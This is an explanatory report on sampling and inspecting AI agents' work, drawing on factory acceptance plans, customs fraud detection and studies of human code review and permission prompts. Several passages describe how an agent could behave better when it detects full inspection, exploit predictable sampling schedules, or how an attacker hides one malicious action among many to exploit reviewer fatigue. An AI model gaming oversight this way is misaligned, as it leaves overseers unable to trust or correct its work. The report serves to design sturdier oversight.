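To qualify for lighter inspection under the 1963 military rules, a supplier needed ten accepted lots in a row, a low total number of faults in the samples, steady production and the consent of the authority in charge. If 50 items are sampled from each lot and a lot is accepted with at most one faulty item, a supplier with a 1% fault rate has a 39% chance of getting ten lots in a row accepted. At a 2% fault rate the chance is 5%, and at 5% it is about three in a million. This supplier would need 500 inspections, 50 for each of ten lots, to get smaller samples, while Agent A earned a complete exemption with 25 clean inspections.

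Normal inspection resumed if inspectors rejected a single lot, or if production became irregular or was delayed. A record is evidence about the process that produced it, so a change in that process is a reason to stop relying on the record, even before any faults appear. ISO likewise requires separate treatment for each producer and each production process. For AI agents, the equivalent is restoring closer inspection whenever someone changes the underlying model, the instructions, the tools or the type of task.

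Skip-lot sampling reacts more slowly than Dodge's plan. Suppose inspectors open one lot of 500 in four, chosen at random, and again take samples of 50 with an acceptance number of 1. They check 2.5% of all items. If the fault rate jumps from 1% to 5%, they reject a lot after about 2,800 items have been produced, on average. Dodge's plan with f at 2.5% would find a fault after 800. The lot plan is slower because it needs two faults in one sample. For a producer still at 1%, it also raises fewer alarms, about one every 22,000 items instead of one every 4,000. An overseer should prefer the faster rule if escaped faults do serious harm and the slower one if full inspection is expensive.

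### Where AI agents break the assumptions

Dodge's formula assumes a process in statistical control, which *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* (Derman, Johns and Lieberman, 1959) defines as a constant probability of a fault and no dependence between items. The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every fault and that the producer does not respond to inspection. All of these assumptions can fail for AI agents, mostly in ways that lead to too little inspection.

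Agents' faults often come in bursts. One wrong instruction can spoil every task it applies to, and agents that share a model may fail together. Suppose an agent repeatedly fails ten tasks in a row and then completes 190 correctly. Its fault rate is 5%, so the formula predicts that the overseer will inspect 59% of its work. The overseer actually inspects only 26%, because the long clean stretches always return the agent to sampling before the next burst. The overseer misses about a third of the bursts completely, and 2.9% of tasks remain faulty, above the supposed maximum of 2.2%.

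If the overseer re-examines the previous ten tasks each time sampling finds a fault, the remaining fault rate falls from 2.9% to 1.7%. This requires a complete log, and it repairs the damage only if the faulty work can still be undone.

Agents also change suddenly, for example when a provider updates a model. With f at 10%, an average of nine faults will escape before the overseer finds one. If an agent's new fault rate is 5%, finding a fault takes an average of 200 tasks, or ten weeks for an agent that does only 20 tasks a week. An agent that improves needs only 50 clean tasks to earn lighter inspection, so unnecessary heavier inspection ends quickly.

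Inspectors who overlook faults make an agent look better than it is. If they recognise only half the faults, the share of work inspected for an agent with a true fault rate of 5% falls from 59% to 28%.

A producer that responds to inspection can do the most harm. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still limits outgoing faults when the process is not stable, but the limit is much higher. It is

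(1 − f) / (1 + i·f)

or 15% with the usual numbers. Hryniewicz describes the worst case as an "evil demon" who tries to outsmart the inspector. The demon produces 50 perfect items to get through full inspection and then nothing but faulty ones. On average the inspector catches the tenth faulty item, so nine out of every 60 items are faulty and escape.

An AI agent could come close to this without malice if it works more carefully when it can tell that someone is checking everything. It might be able to tell from reviewers' comments in the files it edits. Even the 15% limit holds only if the agent cannot predict which tasks the overseer will sample. Hryniewicz lists inspecting every nth item as an acceptable way to sample, but an agent could exploit that as easily as any other fixed schedule.

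Producers can also respond by improving. The stated aim of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999) is to induce suppliers to maintain quality through the "economic and psychological pressure" of rejected lots. The people who configure an agent, or the company that sells it, may feel that pressure. If they correct the agent's instructions after each finding, its fault rate will fall and the formula will overstate how much inspection the agent needs.

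Finally, the plan requires enough inspectors to check everything when quality falls. For 10,000 tasks a month, the overseer needs about 1,550 inspections at a fault rate of 1% and 5,900 at 5%. An overseer with a fixed budget cannot do this when many agents deteriorate at once. A later American military standard addressed this by limiting how long full inspection could last. At the limit, inspectors suspended inspection until someone took corrective action. The equivalent for AI is to pause the agent, since letting unchecked work through would defeat the purpose of the plan.

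### A plan that holds up against a strategic producer

Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proposed a plan in 1945 that limits faults however quality varies. An overseer could apply it to AI agents as follows:

1. Divide the next 1,000 tasks into 100 blocks of ten.
2. When the agent finishes a block, inspect one task from it at random.
3. After finding a second fault, inspect all the tasks in the remaining blocks.
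4. Start again with the next 1,000 tasks.

For every fault the random sample catches in a block, it misses nine on average. Sampling stops at the second catch, so on average at most 18 faults per 1,000 tasks (1.8%) escape. The worst case under Dodge's plan is 15%. An agent gains nothing from knowing whether it is under full inspection, because the overseer chooses which tasks to inspect only after the whole block is finished.

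This protection requires little extra inspection. At a steady fault rate of 1%, the overseer inspects about 19% of tasks, compared with 15.5% under Dodge's plan. At 5%, the figures are 65% and 59%.

However, the plan starts every group of 1,000 tasks with light inspection, even if the agent did very badly on the previous group, so a bad agent never loses the privilege for long. An overseer could add a rule that a new group starts with light inspection only if the previous one passed. The 1.8% limit would still hold, because that rule can only add inspections. But like Dodge's, the limit depends on inspectors recognising the faults in the work they check.

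### Proposals for sampling agents' work

Like these factory plans, the spot checks that Gibbs and colleagues proposed in 2026 never let the inspection probability reach zero. tianpan.co's July 2026 blog post *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output* suggests adopting the factory system more directly. An inspection lot might be one workflow's code changes for the week or one day's summaries of support tickets. Each lot should contain work from only one workflow, because fault rates differ between workflows. If three of 50 sampled changes are faulty, a person reviews the rest of the lot and checks what the same workflow produced recently, which would help with bursts of faults.

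The post also criticises the common rule of reviewing a fixed percentage of everything, saying it checks too much of small lots and too little of large ones. Its figures imply the opposite. It gives a sample of 50 for a lot of 500 and 125 for a lot of 3,200. A flat 10% rule would take 320 from the larger lot, far more than needed, and only five from a lot of 50, too few to reveal much.

A harder problem is that sampling cannot confirm very low fault rates. tianpan.co suggests tolerating errors in 4% of generated documentation but in only 0.1% of refund decisions. An agent that gets 1% of refunds wrong, ten times the tolerated rate, would still have a 61% chance of showing no errors in a sample of 50. By the 95% bound used earlier, confirming a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean inspections. For an agent that makes 500 refund decisions a month, that means inspecting every decision for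 six months, and the agent would have to stay the same throughout.

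## Customs searches: how much to explore when fraud changes

A factory usually knows when it changes a production process, but nobody tells a customs office when importers switch suppliers or find a new way to avoid duty. Most customs offices open only about 1% to 5% of shipments. Researchers have used import records from four African countries, where officers inspected nearly all shipments, to simulate what happens when a model learns only from the shipments it selects for inspection.

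### How the model ranks shipments

Importers can avoid duty by declaring too low a price, a false country of origin or the wrong type of goods. In *DATE*, Kim, Tsai and colleagues (2020) give the example of declaring a television, which carries 8% duty, as a computer monitor, which carries none.

Their model, also called DATE, runs each import declaration through 100 decision trees. Each tree checks a short chain of conditions, such as whether the goods weigh more than 100 kg and number more than five. The model learns how much weight to give each tree's result for a particular importer and type of goods. It then predicts the probability of fraud and the extra tax an inspection would raise. The World Customs Organization (2020), which helped develop DATE, compares it to the head of an office with 100 analysts who listens most to those who know the importer or the goods.

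The researchers trained DATE on Nigerian records from 2013 to 2016 and tested it on 276,000 shipments from 2017, of which 2.2% were fraudulent. Among the 1% of shipments it ranked highest, 92.7% were fraudulent. The top 10% contained 90% of the frauds and 89% of the unpaid tax. However, the model had learned from complete records, which an office that opens one shipment in ten would not have. For fraudulent shipments, the records also gave customs' corrected values instead of the importer's declared ones, which may have made fraud easier to recognise.

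### Searching only the top of the list

When the team tried DATE at two Nigerian ports, it found that changes in trade could ruin the model's performance. In *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (2020), first titled *Take a Chance*, Kim, Mai and colleagues therefore simulated four or five years of use in three countries, which they call M, N and T. They started with a month of complete records and cut the inspection rate by ten percentage points a week until it reached 10%. Each week after that, the model selected 10% of new shipments for inspection, and the researchers retrained it on the results.

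*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) calls investigating the most suspicious cases *exploitation* and investigating the cases the model is likely to learn most from *exploration*. Kim, Mai and colleagues compared pure exploitation with a rule that chose a tenth of inspections at random, or 1% of all shipments. The last two columns give the 13-week moving average of the extra tax raised as a share of the most that the same number of inspections could have raised.

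| Country | Shipments | Fraud rate | Top-ranked only | One tenth random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.42 million | 1.6% | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| N | 1.93 million | 4.1% | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| T | 4.17 million | 8.2% | 15.6% | 56.7% |

In country T, each rule selected about 411,000 shipments for inspection over the five years. Based on Kim and colleagues' breakdown, pure exploitation found about 48,000 frauds and raised $155 million, while the rule with exploration found about 115,000 and raised $535 million. The explored shipments themselves brought in only about $7 million. Nearly all of the gain came from training the model on their results, which improved its selection of other shipments.

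Without exploration, the model kept selecting shipments from the same 1,392 importers. It selected about 255,000 shipments that the other rule did not, and only 5.9% of these were fraudulent. That is less than the country's overall fraud rate, so officers would have done better to pick the same number at random.

This can happen through one of the model's inputs, a risk indicator that is 1 for the 10% of importers with the highest past fraud rates and 0 for all others. An importer that customs has never inspected therefore gets the same 0 as one with a long clean record.

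One importer in country T made 59 shipments between January 2015 and August 2017. Eight were fraudulent, and the simulated inspections missed all eight. Then an exploratory search of a $478 shipment found $71 in unpaid tax. The updated model flagged the importer's later shipments, and inspections caught two more frauds, worth $774 and $2,387. Pure exploitation never selected this importer for inspection. Kim and colleagues count 1,652 importers with a similar pattern of occasional fraud who were inspected under the rule with exploration. Pure exploitation reached only 74 of them.

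That search involved some luck. If 1% of shipments are searched at random, an importer with 59 shipments has a 55% chance of avoiding a random search, and the chance of catching any of eight frauds is under 8%. Random searches worked in country T because the model could apply what it learned from one importer to others.

### When exploration pays for itself

At first, exploration costs the unpaid tax that the lowest-ranked targeted inspections would have found. In the Nigerian test, raising the inspection rate from 5% to 10% increased the share of unpaid tax recovered only from 84% to 89%. An office that opens 10% of shipments and chooses a tenth of those at random would therefore lose less than one percentage point of the unpaid tax at first.

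With a smaller inspection budget, exploration loses a larger share of the frauds caught. At an inspection rate of 1%, even the lowest-ranked targeted searches would find fraud at least two thirds of the time, compared with about 2% for random searches. Making a tenth of the searches random would lose 7% to 10% of the frauds caught.

The benefit of exploring depends on how much trade changes and how long the office can wait. In country T, the main source of one group of goods shifted within two years from two countries to a third. Kim and colleagues found that after 120 weeks the best exploration share was 30% in country T and 1% in country M. In their test on a single year of artificial data, pure exploitation raised 30.3% of the possible revenue and the rule with random searches raised 29.1%. A year may be too short for what the office learns from random searches to make up for the revenue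 they lose.

All these simulations assume that inspections reveal every fraud. They also replay shipments from a time when importers expected officers to inspect nearly everything. If officers inspected only 10%, importers would probably cheat more and try to work out which shipments the model doesn't select.

### Adjusting the share as trade changes

An office doesn't know its best exploration share in advance. Mai, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, tested a method called ADAPT that chooses a new share each week. ("Concept drift" is the machine-learning term for drift in the data a model has to predict.) ADAPT works as follows:

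1. Convert each declaration into 16 numbers and measure how far the new week's declarations differ from those of the past four weeks. The measure is the *earth mover's distance*, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. Dividing it by an upper bound gives a drift score s between 0 and 1.
2. Take the 21 possible shares from 0% to 100% in steps of five points, and keep only those within 25 points of s. A score of 0.3 leaves the shares from 5% to 55%.
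3. Draw one of these at random, favouring shares with higher weights.
4. After the inspections, compare the week's precision, meaning the share of inspected shipments that were fraudulent, with an average of past weeks that counts recent ones more.
5. Multiply the chosen share's weight by e^(ηR/p), where R is the difference from step 4 divided by this week's precision, p is the chance that the draw would pick that share, and η is 3.

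Dividing by p is another use of inverse-probability weighting. It is needed because the method gets results only for the share it tried. But the update is very sensitive. If a share had a 10% chance of being drawn and precision then rises from an average of 20% to 21%, the share's weight more than quadruples, even though one week's rise could easily be luck.

Mai and colleagues added a fourth country, C, and used a simpler ranking model than DATE. They inspected 10% of shipments, except in country M, where they inspected 2%. The table compares ADAPT, no exploration, and the fixed exploration share that did best in the last six months. An office could know that share only in hindsight. The figures are again shares of the possible revenue.

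| Country and period | No exploration | ADAPT | Best fixed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, whole run | 14% | 44% | 44% (10% exploration) |
| T, last six months | 11% | 57% | 64% |
| C, whole run | 26% | 28% | 28% (20% exploration) |
| C, last six months | 29% | 37% | 38% |
| M, whole run | 62% | 56% | 62% (no exploration) |
| M, last six months | 97% | 89% | 97% |
| N, whole run | 74% | 71% | 74% (no exploration) |
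| N, last six months | 78% | 75% | 78% |

In country C, pure exploitation had the highest precision at first, but from 2018 a 20% exploration share did better. In country T, pure exploitation eventually did worse than choosing every shipment at random. Over the last two years, it raised 9.0% of the possible revenue, while random selection raised 9.7%.

ADAPT did much better than pure exploitation in country T, particularly on shipments from new importers, where it raised 13.2% of the possible revenue and pure exploitation raised 1.1%. But its advantage over a sensible fixed share of exploration is doubtful. A fixed share of 10% did better in country T by the end. ADAPT beat only seven of the eleven fixed shares that Mai and colleagues tried in M, and eight in N. Since pure exploitation did best in those two countries and full exploration did very badly, 10% was probably among the shares that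 beat ADAPT.

The drift score is part of the reason, because it measures how much declarations change, whether or not the change makes the fraud model worse. Late in the runs it was about 0.2 in both C and N, but exploration helped in C but not in N. The score could also miss importers who start undervaluing the same goods from the same countries, because a small change in declared prices might barely alter the distribution.

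Even so, the score was the more useful of ADAPT's two signals. Without it, ADAPT raised only 24% of the possible revenue in country C in the last six months, less than with no exploration.

### Uncertain cases or random ones

An office can explore by searching the shipments the model is least certain about, rather than random ones, in the hope of learning more from each search. Kim and colleagues tested BADGE, an existing method that selects a varied set of shipments whose results would change the model most. They also tested their own version, bATE, which adds a preference for uncertain cases and high expected revenue.

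When exploration used the whole budget, these methods were far better than random selection. In country T, bATE raised 49.5% of the possible revenue and random selection raised 11.1%. But when exploration used a tenth of the budget and DATE chose the rest, the advantage almost disappeared. In country T, bATE reached 57.6% and random selection 56.7%, while in country M random selection was slightly ahead, at 61.5% against 61.3%. Kim and colleagues advise customs offices to start with a simple exploration method.

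The more elaborate methods also rely on the model that exploration is supposed to correct. bATE multiplies two quantities that both shrink as the model becomes more confident. The first is the size of the change that a result would make to the model, if the model's own guess were right. The second is the uncertainty score

1 − 1.8 · |y − 0.5|

where y is the predicted probability of fraud. This score is 1 for an even chance of fraud and never falls below 0.1, a minimum that Kim and colleagues set in case the model is overconfident. But the first quantity has no such minimum. For two otherwise similar shipments, one with a predicted fraud probability of 50% and one with 1%, the product is over 400 times larger for the first. If the 1% is badly wrong, bATE is unlikely to find out.

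Random selection gives both shipments the same known chance of being searched, which estimates of total fraud require, and importers gain nothing by learning how the model works. Kim and colleagues partly recognise the problem in a third method, gATE, which switches to random searches when the model performs badly on recent data. The switch helps only if the failure shows up in the recent data, and it may not when inspections follow the ranking.

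*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that always investigating the most suspicious insurance claim can prevent a model from learning the truth. As a compromise, it proposes choosing claims at random in proportion to their believed probability of fraud. A claim rated at 0.1% would then have a hundredth of the chance of one rated at 10%. This keeps every chance above zero, but a wrongly trusted claimant could still go uninvestigated for a very long time, so an overseer would also want a fixed minimum chance.

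Random searches find rare violations slowly. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) discusses border stations that search some travellers again after clearing them, to estimate what the first search missed. If 30 people carry contraband and the first search catches 70% of them, nine get through. A thorough second search of a random 10% of those cleared would find 0.9 of the nine on average, too few for a useful estimate.

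Some customs offices combine several methods. Korean customs slides published by APEC, the Asia-Pacific trade forum, describe random selection alongside AI and fixed rules, with inspection rates that depend on a company's compliance record. They also list an exemption for large corporations that officers have selected repeatedly. If that exemption also covers random selection, those companies have no guaranteed minimum chance of inspection.

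### Agents that change overnight

Trade patterns usually shift over months, but a new model version, prompt or tool can change how an AI agent does every task within a day. If the organisation running the agent knows when the change happens, it can reset the rating and restore closer inspection then, as under the factory rules, without waiting for a drift score to rise. It still needs a permanent minimum rate of random audits for unannounced changes, such as when a provider updates a model without changing its name.

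An overseer could also calculate a drift score from agents' logs, for example by comparing which tools they use and which files they edit. This requires no inspections, but as in customs, it may miss faults in work that looks the same as before. The overseer should compare new logs with those from the period when the agent earned its rating. With ADAPT's four-week baseline, a sudden change would become part of the baseline within a month, and the score could return to normal before anyone had inspected the changed agent. A low score is a poor reason to stop random inspections, though ADAPT can draw an exploration share of 0% whenever its score is 0.25 or less.

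An overseer can also give inspections less weight as they age. *FraudFox* (2026) describes a fraud-detection system, used in online retail, that gives evidence exponentially less weight over time to keep up with fraudsters' changing tactics. If an overseer reduced the weight of past inspections by 20% a month, the 25 clean inspections of agent A in the opening example would count as about 6.6 after six months. A's estimated failure rate would still be zero, but the 95% upper bound would have risen from 11% to 37%. An overseer who ranks agents by that bound would soon inspect A again.

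## Human review of coding agents: approval rises and scrutiny falls

The customs simulations assumed that a search always reveals fraud. People who review the work of coding agents, which write and change software, miss some faults, and they may miss more as they get used to an agent. A reviewer who has seen an agent do well may read its next change less closely, find fewer faults and so trust it even more. This can happen without any formal rating, and even when the reviewer inspects as many changes as before.

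### What reviewers did as they gained experience

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines reviews of agents' code in public software projects over seven months of 2025. It covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten changes by agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. A reviewer could approve a change, request changes or only comment. The table compares the earliest and latest tenths of the reviewers' work.

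| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The shift is smaller between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, with approval rising from 30.1% to 36.8%. About 52% of reviewers approved more often in the second half, and 28% approved less often.

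Approval rose only for agents' changes. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' changes and 37.8% of changes written by people in the same projects. Approval of people's changes had fallen to 29.1% by June, while approval of agents' changes reached 41.7% in July. One possible reason, unrelated to scrutiny, is that developers gave agents more of the routine work and kept the difficult changes for themselves.

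### Better code or weaker review

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that agents' code is usually sound. They may have had too much to review and approved code to clear the backlog. Or they may have started approving out of habit, without checking the code properly.

They favour habit under a growing workload as the explanation, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that a reviewer who had only learned to trust the agents would approve more often but inspect changes as thoroughly as before. The median wait between a change being submitted and reviewed also grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which they attribute to longer queues.

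But comments are a poor measure of effort, because a careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to write. If the agents improved, approvals would rise and comments would fall, especially for reviewers whose agents improved most. The developers of all four main agents updated them during 2025. The agents' code changes did not get shorter, but they could still have contained fewer mistakes.

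Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from the effect of the date, and found that approval rose mainly with experience. However, the two effects are hard to separate because each reviewer's experience increases with the date, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews.

A simple calculation shows how different the possibilities are. Suppose reviewers request changes whenever they find a serious fault, and 14% of changes contain one. If reviewers recognise 80% of these faults, they request changes in 11.2% of reviews. This figure can fall to 5.6% in two ways:

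| | Early reviews | Late reviews, if code improved | Late reviews, if scrutiny fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes with a serious fault | 14% | 7% | 14% |
| Detection rate | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Reviews that request changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Changes whose fault goes unnoticed | 2.8% | 1.4% | 8.4% |

The number of unnoticed faults halves in one case and triples in the other, but the review records look the same. Yu and colleagues cannot tell these cases apart because, as they acknowledge, they had no direct measure of code quality.

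Approval cannot serve as that measure. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran an automated code checker on 1,210 agent-written bug fixes from the same dataset, all of which projects had accepted. These fixes often introduced new problems, some of them severe, and the study concludes that acceptance is not a reliable sign of quality.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* found that, at the company that ordered its developers to double their output, the share of changes with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share of changes that undid earlier ones, the only measure of what happened after approval, declined slightly. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but developers undo a change only after somebody notices a problem, and many defects stay unnoticed for a long time or get fixed in other ways.

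In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers said they were less willing to accept AI-written changes without further explanation than human-written ones, even when the automated tests passed. For changes meant to reorganise code without altering what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. These survey answers may differ from what reviewers approve at the end of a long queue.

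A project could check whether scrutiny has fallen by having fresh reviewers inspect a random sample of the changes it approved early and late, without telling them which are which. If the late approvals contain more faults, scrutiny has fallen.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that human review comments per line of code had declined in leading open-source AI projects as output grew. They propose that independent auditors pick pieces of work and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. If those people can't, work on that piece would stop until they can. Such an audit would show when people had approved work they didn't understand, although a person can understand a change and still miss a fault in it.

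### From approving each step to stepping in

Many coding agents ask the user for permission before they run a command or delete a file. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on automatic approval for all actions in about 20% of their sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

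Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

A higher rate of interruptions does not establish this, though it may be true. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In about 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14%, users had got enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. People who reach 750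 sessions within a few months of signing up probably differ from those who stop after ten.

Anthropic would need to know what share of harmful actions users stop in time to tell active supervision from complacency. Independent graders could look for harmful actions in a random sample of sessions and compare the share that new and experienced users prevented. Attentive users would interrupt mostly when the agent was about to do damage, while complacent users might interrupt just as often because it was slow, and still let the damage happen. Even an attentive user may step in too late if the action has already started and cannot be undone.

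Other evidence suggests that people who supervise one part of an agent's work carefully can neglect another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who didn't. An overseer therefore cannot assume someone who is good at reviewing code is also good at checking commands.

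Repeated approvals do not show that a user trusts the agent. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command to run a script but not what the script would do, so paying more attention to it would not help much.

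### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test of how well people check commands. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but were not told which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it.

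This was a *seeded test*, which places known faults in the stream of work to see whether the inspector catches them. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Combining the testers' review with the automated check would have added little. The testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that the automated check let through, so together they would have caught 89.6%. If human and automated mistakes were unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. A second reviewer is less useful when it tends to miss the same faults as the first, which also matters when AI agents check each other.

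The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake would not have destroyed their own files, so they may have been less careful than developers working on real systems. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the results don't show whether a few testers were good inspectors or many were mediocre ones. Anthropic does not report how often the testers blocked harmless commands.

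Differences between the people tested might also explain the decline during a session. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command. If the timing was not random, the people who answered 50 prompts before seeing it may have been those who clicked fastest, and they may have been careless from the start.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It published the figures when it announced that auto mode would become the default for most subscribers, and it says that business customers who use the mode complete about 25% more code changes. An average tester clicking through prompts is also an easy standard to beat. Anthropic reported in an earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be from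 9% to 30%. In the same post, Anthropic calls the check "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

The announcement also reports on real sessions that a safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But these figures cover only flagged sessions, and users chose the mode themselves. The developer Simon Willison, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), accepted that automated checks are better than constant prompts, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim to have blocked attacks hidden in material that agents read.

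The exact size of the gap may not carry over to other settings, but the experiment shows that an approval rate doesn't measure how often reviewers catch dangerous commands. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which could be reasonable if almost all the commands are harmless. Only the planted commands showed how often people would approve a dangerous one.

### When a clean inspection proves little

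If an agent fails a share q of its tasks and inspectors detect a share d of those failures, they find faults in q × d of the tasks they inspect. At the testers' detection rate of 13.6%, an agent that failed 10% of its tasks would appear to fail 1.4%, and it would keep its good rating however many tasks were inspected.

The upper bounds from earlier sections need the same correction. The 11% bound for agent A, after 25 clean inspections, assumed perfect inspectors. If inspectors recognise half of all faults, the bound rises to 23%, and if they recognise only 13.6%, it rises to 83%. At 5%, the rate late in the testers' sessions, the clean record can't rule out any failure rate, because even an agent that failed every task would have a 28% chance of passing all 25 inspections.

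Missed faults also make a random audit floor less effective. If an overseer inspects 10% of every agent's tasks and recognises 13.6% of the faults, the audits expose only 1.4% of faulty tasks, so a bad agent goes undiscovered for longer. Fewer but more thorough inspections may be better. If spending twice as long on each inspection raises the detection rate from 20% to 60%, half as many inspections will find 1.5 times as many faults in the same total time.

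Reviewers are also likely to be worst at catching faults in the work of the highest-rated agents. Research on visual search has found that people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. As an agent improves, its faults become rarer, so reviewers may overlook a larger share of them. If the agent later gets worse, reviewers who have grown used to clean work may be slow to notice.

An overseer who knows the detection rate can correct for it by dividing the observed fault rate by the detection rate. In the policing section's example, this gives the true failure rate of 10% for both the distrusted agent (9% divided by 90%) and the trusted agent (5% divided by 50%). The overseer has to measure detection separately for agents with good and bad ratings, because a single average would leave much of the trusted agent's advantage in place.

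### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airports have used seeded tests for decades. Software called *threat image projection* adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the security officer presses a button to report a threat, the system shows whether it was a test. The United States Transportation Security Administration's page *Threat Image Projection* describes the tests as part of officers' daily work.

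*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million projected-image tests of 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the officers. Officers found the item in 79% of 1,184 covert tests, and those who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding it. The projected images therefore helped identify the better inspectors. But officers caught a larger share of them than of the real items, so an overseer who relied on the projected images alone would overestimate how often officers detect real items.

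Some of the test images used in X-ray baggage screening are too easy to recognise as tests. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers rated a sample and judged 34% of the images to have visible flaws or to show an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for images of loose items in a tray and 8% for images of bags. A planted software bug could be just as obvious if it looked unlike anything the agent normally writes. Overseers can avoid this by copying faults that agents have made, but these are all faults that somebody once noticed, so the measured detection rate may still be too high.

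The tests also need replacing. The average score at the European airport rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell whether officers had become better at finding threats or had learned to recognise the images. As scores approached the maximum, the number of tests needed to distinguish between officers with moderate reliability rose from 93 to 189.

Code reviewers handle far fewer items than airport officers. The airport added a threat to 2.9% of images, so an officer saw 100 tests in about 3,400 bags. Someone who reviews 50 code changes a month, one in twenty with a planted fault, would need more than three years to see 100. A team of 20 such reviewers would see 100 in two months. If they caught 80, an overseer of AI agents would know the team's detection rate to within about eight percentage points. The overseer can therefore measure a team, or compare how often it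 catches faults from trusted and distrusted agents, much sooner than it can measure individual reviewers.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose planting known errors in agents' output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, different work or retraining. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may start trying to score well on the tests instead of trying to find errors. Using the results to correct ratings and adjust workloads, but not to set pay, would reduce both problems. The overseer also has to keep planted errors out of working software, as Anthropic's experiment did by changing only the text on the screen.

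Seeded tests may improve detection as well as measure it, because they make faults more common. If 1% of an agent's changes are faulty and the overseer plants faults in another 3%, reviewers will see a fault about once every 25 changes instead of once every 100. If this does improve detection, the measured detection rate applies only while the tests continue.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop through training. If developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success, they may train agents to produce confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which tired reviewers approve. Approvals would then rise while scrutiny fell further. Developers could detect this by comparing approvals with an independent measure of how often reviewers catch problems.

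### When more review catches less

Sending more work to reviewers can lower the number of faults they catch. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who checks actions that an automated guard flags as risky. The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%.

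Suppose C is 25 and an agent takes 100 actions in random order, ten of them dangerous. If the reviewer checks all 100, the average detection rate is 56%, so the reviewer catches 5.6 dangerous actions. If the guard sends the reviewer only 50 actions, including nine of the dangerous ones, the average detection rate is 87% and the reviewer catches 7.8. Halving the number of reviews helps here because the guard removes mostly harmless actions. If the guard picked 50 at random, the reviewer would catch only 4.4.

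Turan ran the simulation on 125 deliberately difficult actions. With C at 25, safety was highest when the guard sent 64% of actions to the reviewer. At that rate, 42% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 57% when the guard sent every action. An attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time if the guard sent most of them for review. If the guard sent about a quarter of them, the reviewer stayed alert enough to stop the attack.

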